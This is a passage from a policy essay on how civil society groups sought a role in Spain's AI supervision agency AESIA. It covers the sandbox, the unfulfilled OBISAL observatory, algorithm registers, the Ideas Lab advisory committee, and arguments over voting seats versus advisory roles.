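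The digital ministry finally chose twelve high-risk systems for the sandbox in April 2025, in fields such as employment, biometrics and critical infrastructure. AESIA published sixteen guides that December, two years after Spain's EU presidency, when the country had meant to present its guidance. The companies taking part could still prepare for duties not yet in force, but the AI Act had been law since August 2024, so their experience came too late to change its original text.

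In February 2023, AlgorithmWatch called the overall plan for AESIA "very industry-friendly" and wrote that it left little space for civil society. The sandbox supports that judgement. A company selling recruitment software could show officials which requirements were expensive or unclear, but people rejected by the software had no comparable way to explain how it had affected them. The sandbox needed companies because it would have had nothing to test without them, but the government could have invited job applicants and trade unions as well.

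OdiseIA, which signed the 2022 letter, was helping to write the government's guidance while other signatories couldn't get a reply. But it was working as a contractor. It could bring its own views on ethics to the guides, but it had no mandate to speak for the other signatories.

Membrives has made no known comment on the sandbox. The closest thing to a view from her allies is a declaration of 5 October 2023, in which the IA Ciudadana coalition mentioned the sandbox and AESIA as measures Spain had taken to become a leader in AI, and criticised neither. The coalition objects to letting companies classify their own systems, but this differs from the self-assessment in the sandbox guides. A company that decides its system is not high-risk avoids most of the duties, whereas one filling in a sandbox checklist has accepted that the duties apply and is checking whether it meets them.

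The coalition also wanted organisations to study how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before using it, involve the affected groups in the study, and publish the results. The final AI Act requires such a study mainly from public bodies and private providers of public services, and does not oblige them to involve the people affected.

### The observatory that Spain promised in 2020

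The first national AI strategy, from 2020, offered civil society a more promising opportunity by providing for a public observatory of the social impact of algorithms, known as OBISAL. More than two years later, AlgorithmWatch could find no information about it.

Campaigners say that SEDIA revived the promise in meetings with IA Ciudadana in September 2022 and May 2023. They say it committed to developing OBISAL under AESIA and giving civil society a direct, formal role in it. They made this claim in a proposal for Spain's fifth open government plan, a programme of commitments on transparency and participation.

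Civio probably wrote the proposal. Two of its headings reappear in the comments Civio (2025) submitted on the draft plan on 23 May 2025, and the proposal mentions its writers' own lawsuit over access to software, which fits Civio's case against the government. It must date from after the May 2023 meeting and probably dates from before 20 June 2024, when a workshop discussed civil society's ideas on digital governance (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Nota informativa Taller deliberativo 4*, 2024).

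The September 2022 meeting was probably the one participants described to AlgorithmWatch. If so, the two accounts differ in tone but are compatible, since Artigas could have both refused the groups a role in designing AESIA and offered them one in an observatory that did not yet exist. ECNL's account supports this reading. ECNL reported in 2024 that she had met civil society organisations several times but, apart from mentioning an observatory, had never made clear how they could participate. By then the observatory seemed "non-existent".

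The Council of Ministers approved a new national strategy in May 2024. La Moncloa summarised it a month later under three aims: investing in computing power, models and skills; spreading AI through business and the public sector; and promoting transparent, responsible and "humanistic" AI. In the summary, the government promises wide participation by civil society, AI developers, "social agents" (usually unions and employers), academics and small companies, but does not say what form this would take. The summary does not mention OBISAL, and there is no sign that the observatory ever opened.

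The government placed this participation under AESIA's work as a "Think & Do Tank", which was to anticipate trends and build agreement on the limits of AI. It did not mention civil society when it described how AESIA would enforce the AI Act. Two officials, Artero Muñoz and Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez, had already made a similar distinction in *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial*, where they wrote that AESIA intended to become a centre of reference and analysis before it took up its supervisory role. She was SEDIA's communications director and he headed the AESIA project. Civil society could therefore hope to influence AESIA's views on AI, but the government had not promised it a role in deciding what the agency inspected.

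In mid-2024, according to ECNL, the Spanish coalition was trying to find out from the new minister which of Artigas's promises still stood. It wanted committees and advisory boards that included civil society, and a role in evaluating the systems that public administrations use. Its members also worried that the government was sidelining them while readily welcoming large consultancies and technology companies.

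Civil society groups also wanted public registers of algorithms. La Marea's *Un registro de algoritmos, el primer paso para una IA transparente* (2025) reported that in March 2025 IA Ciudadana proposed a compulsory, accessible national register showing which algorithms were in use, for what purpose and with what effects. Without a register, an invitation to take part is much less useful, because organisations cannot warn AESIA about systems they have never heard of. The proposal that Civio probably wrote describes requests for information on more than a dozen automated systems. Public bodies gave many reasons for refusing, from intellectual property to national security, and the writers had to appeal and then go to court. Civio was still asking for a register in May 2025.

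### The Ideas Lab

AESIA eventually set up a formal body in which outside organisations can take part. AESIA's *The Laboratory* describes an Ideas Lab that studies the effects of AI and proposes policies, guided by an Advisory Committee that identifies problems and opportunities. Working groups then examine particular subjects. They are supposed to meet with citizens, associations and businesses and turn their conclusions into reports and recommendations. AESIA chose four initial themes: women, disinformation, minors and the labour market. Work on the first two was to begin when the committee was established on 9 April 2026.

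The committee has 27 members, whom AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* divides into four sectors:

| Sector | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 9 | Mostly AI researchers, including the chair, Senén Barro, with others such as the philosopher Daniel Innerarity |
| Public sector | 6 | Representatives of the data protection agency, a supercomputing centre, the European Commission's research centre, the UN, UNESCO and the OECD |
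| Business | 5 | Representatives of the employers' confederation CEOE and four technology and digital industry associations |
| Social agents | 7 | Representatives of the unions CCOO and UGT, CECU, the internet users' association Asociación de Internautas, Fundación Hermes, and the think tanks CEPS and ECFR |

Seven officials direct the lab, led by AESIA's president, and the state's Institute of Women has a permanent observer.

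Neither Membrives nor any of the seven groups that drafted the 2022 letter has a place on the committee, but their views may still be represented there. CECU promoted the 2023 letter with six of the original drafters, put the declaration by IA Ciudadana (2023) on its website, and appears to have signed the 2022 letter under an older name. The unions can speak for people whose employers use AI to assign shifts or measure performance.

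The omissions are still serious. The "social agents" include two policy research institutes but no organisation dedicated to racism, migration or disability, although AI in border control and public benefits can do great harm to the people such organisations work with. AESIA could correct some of this by inviting these organisations to the working groups. Its first four themes also leave out the state's own use of AI. Civio has the most experience in that area, and a lab led by a secretary of state may be least eager to start there.

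By contrast, the Catalan government brought Lafede.cat into its data ethics committee and onto the advisory council of its AI observatory in 2023, as an expert on human rights. The federation thought it could act as a counterweight to members who saw technology as the answer to social problems. Both bodies are consultative, so although Lafede.cat was better placed to argue its case, it had no power to make decisions.

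### Seats or advice?

AESIA's Advisory Committee is also consultative. Its reports help the Ideas Lab choose subjects, but AESIA doesn't mention any duty to follow them or to explain a refusal. If the committee recommended a study of software that employers use to dismiss people, AESIA could do nothing. A member of the Governing Council could at least vote against a budget that left no money for the study.

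The first argument for giving civil society seats on the council is that its organisations know about harms officials may not see. A union hears from delivery riders whose accounts an algorithm has suspended, and can notice a pattern long before any company reports a fault. Civio similarly found that BOSCO, the program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, was turning away people entitled to the discount. Albert Sabater, director of Catalonia's Observatory of Ethics in AI, told AlgorithmWatch that people want a say while systems are being designed, as well as after something goes wrong.

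This is a good argument for listening to such organisations early and giving them documents, but it doesn't show that they need a vote. A union on an advisory committee can explain how riders lose their accounts just as well as one with a vote. A vote would matter if officials heard the explanation and ignored it, and the campaigners' experience with Artigas suggests this is a real danger.

The second argument is about legitimacy. IA Ciudadana maintained that everyone has a right to take part in public decisions that affect their lives, and that broad participation makes those decisions fairer and more democratic. Few people would dispute the principle, but it is harder to apply to a council with nine votes. Voters elect the parliament, which supports or removes the government that appoints AESIA's leaders, but they don't elect CECU or Algorights. If an agency run partly by campaigners ruined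 a small company with an unjustified fine, voters could punish the minister but could do little about the campaigners.

It is also difficult to decide who should represent whom. The signatories on Fair Trials' copy of the 2022 letter include two taxi groups, which are entitled to a view on algorithms but also compete with ride-hailing companies that depend on them. A taxi representative who voted on whether to investigate one of those companies would be judging a rival. Even organisations without commercial interests may disagree. Unions might accept software that monitors workers if it prevents accidents, while a privacy group might oppose it on principle.

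Giving campaigners seats also risks capture. Employers would ask for the same number, and they could usually afford to send better-prepared people to every meeting. Campaigners themselves might become reluctant to criticise an agency they helped to run, particularly if they relied on government grants. Advisers can become reluctant too, but they find it easier to resign and say why because they aren't responsible for the agency's decisions.

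Most of these objections are strongest when AESIA decides individual cases. A campaign group that had complained about an employer's software should not help decide whether the complaint was justified. A single seat for civil society on the Governing Council, which deals with budgets and appointments, is easier to defend. The council already has a place for an outside expert, so this would not be a radical change. The ministry's majority would almost always outvote the new member, but the member would see the papers before a decision and could object while there was still time to change it.

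For inspections and fines, advice seems the better form of participation, but AESIA should have to respond to it. Otherwise participation depends on goodwill, as it does in the Netherlands. The Dutch data protection authority meets civil society groups, sends them questionnaires and has used their information in its reports on AI risks, but ECNL found that the groups have no formal right to be involved. AESIA could publish the committee's recommendations, reply to each within a fixed period and let groups outside the committee submit their own. Artigas had no such obligation in 2022, which made it easy for her department to meet the campaigners once and then leave them waiting for four months.
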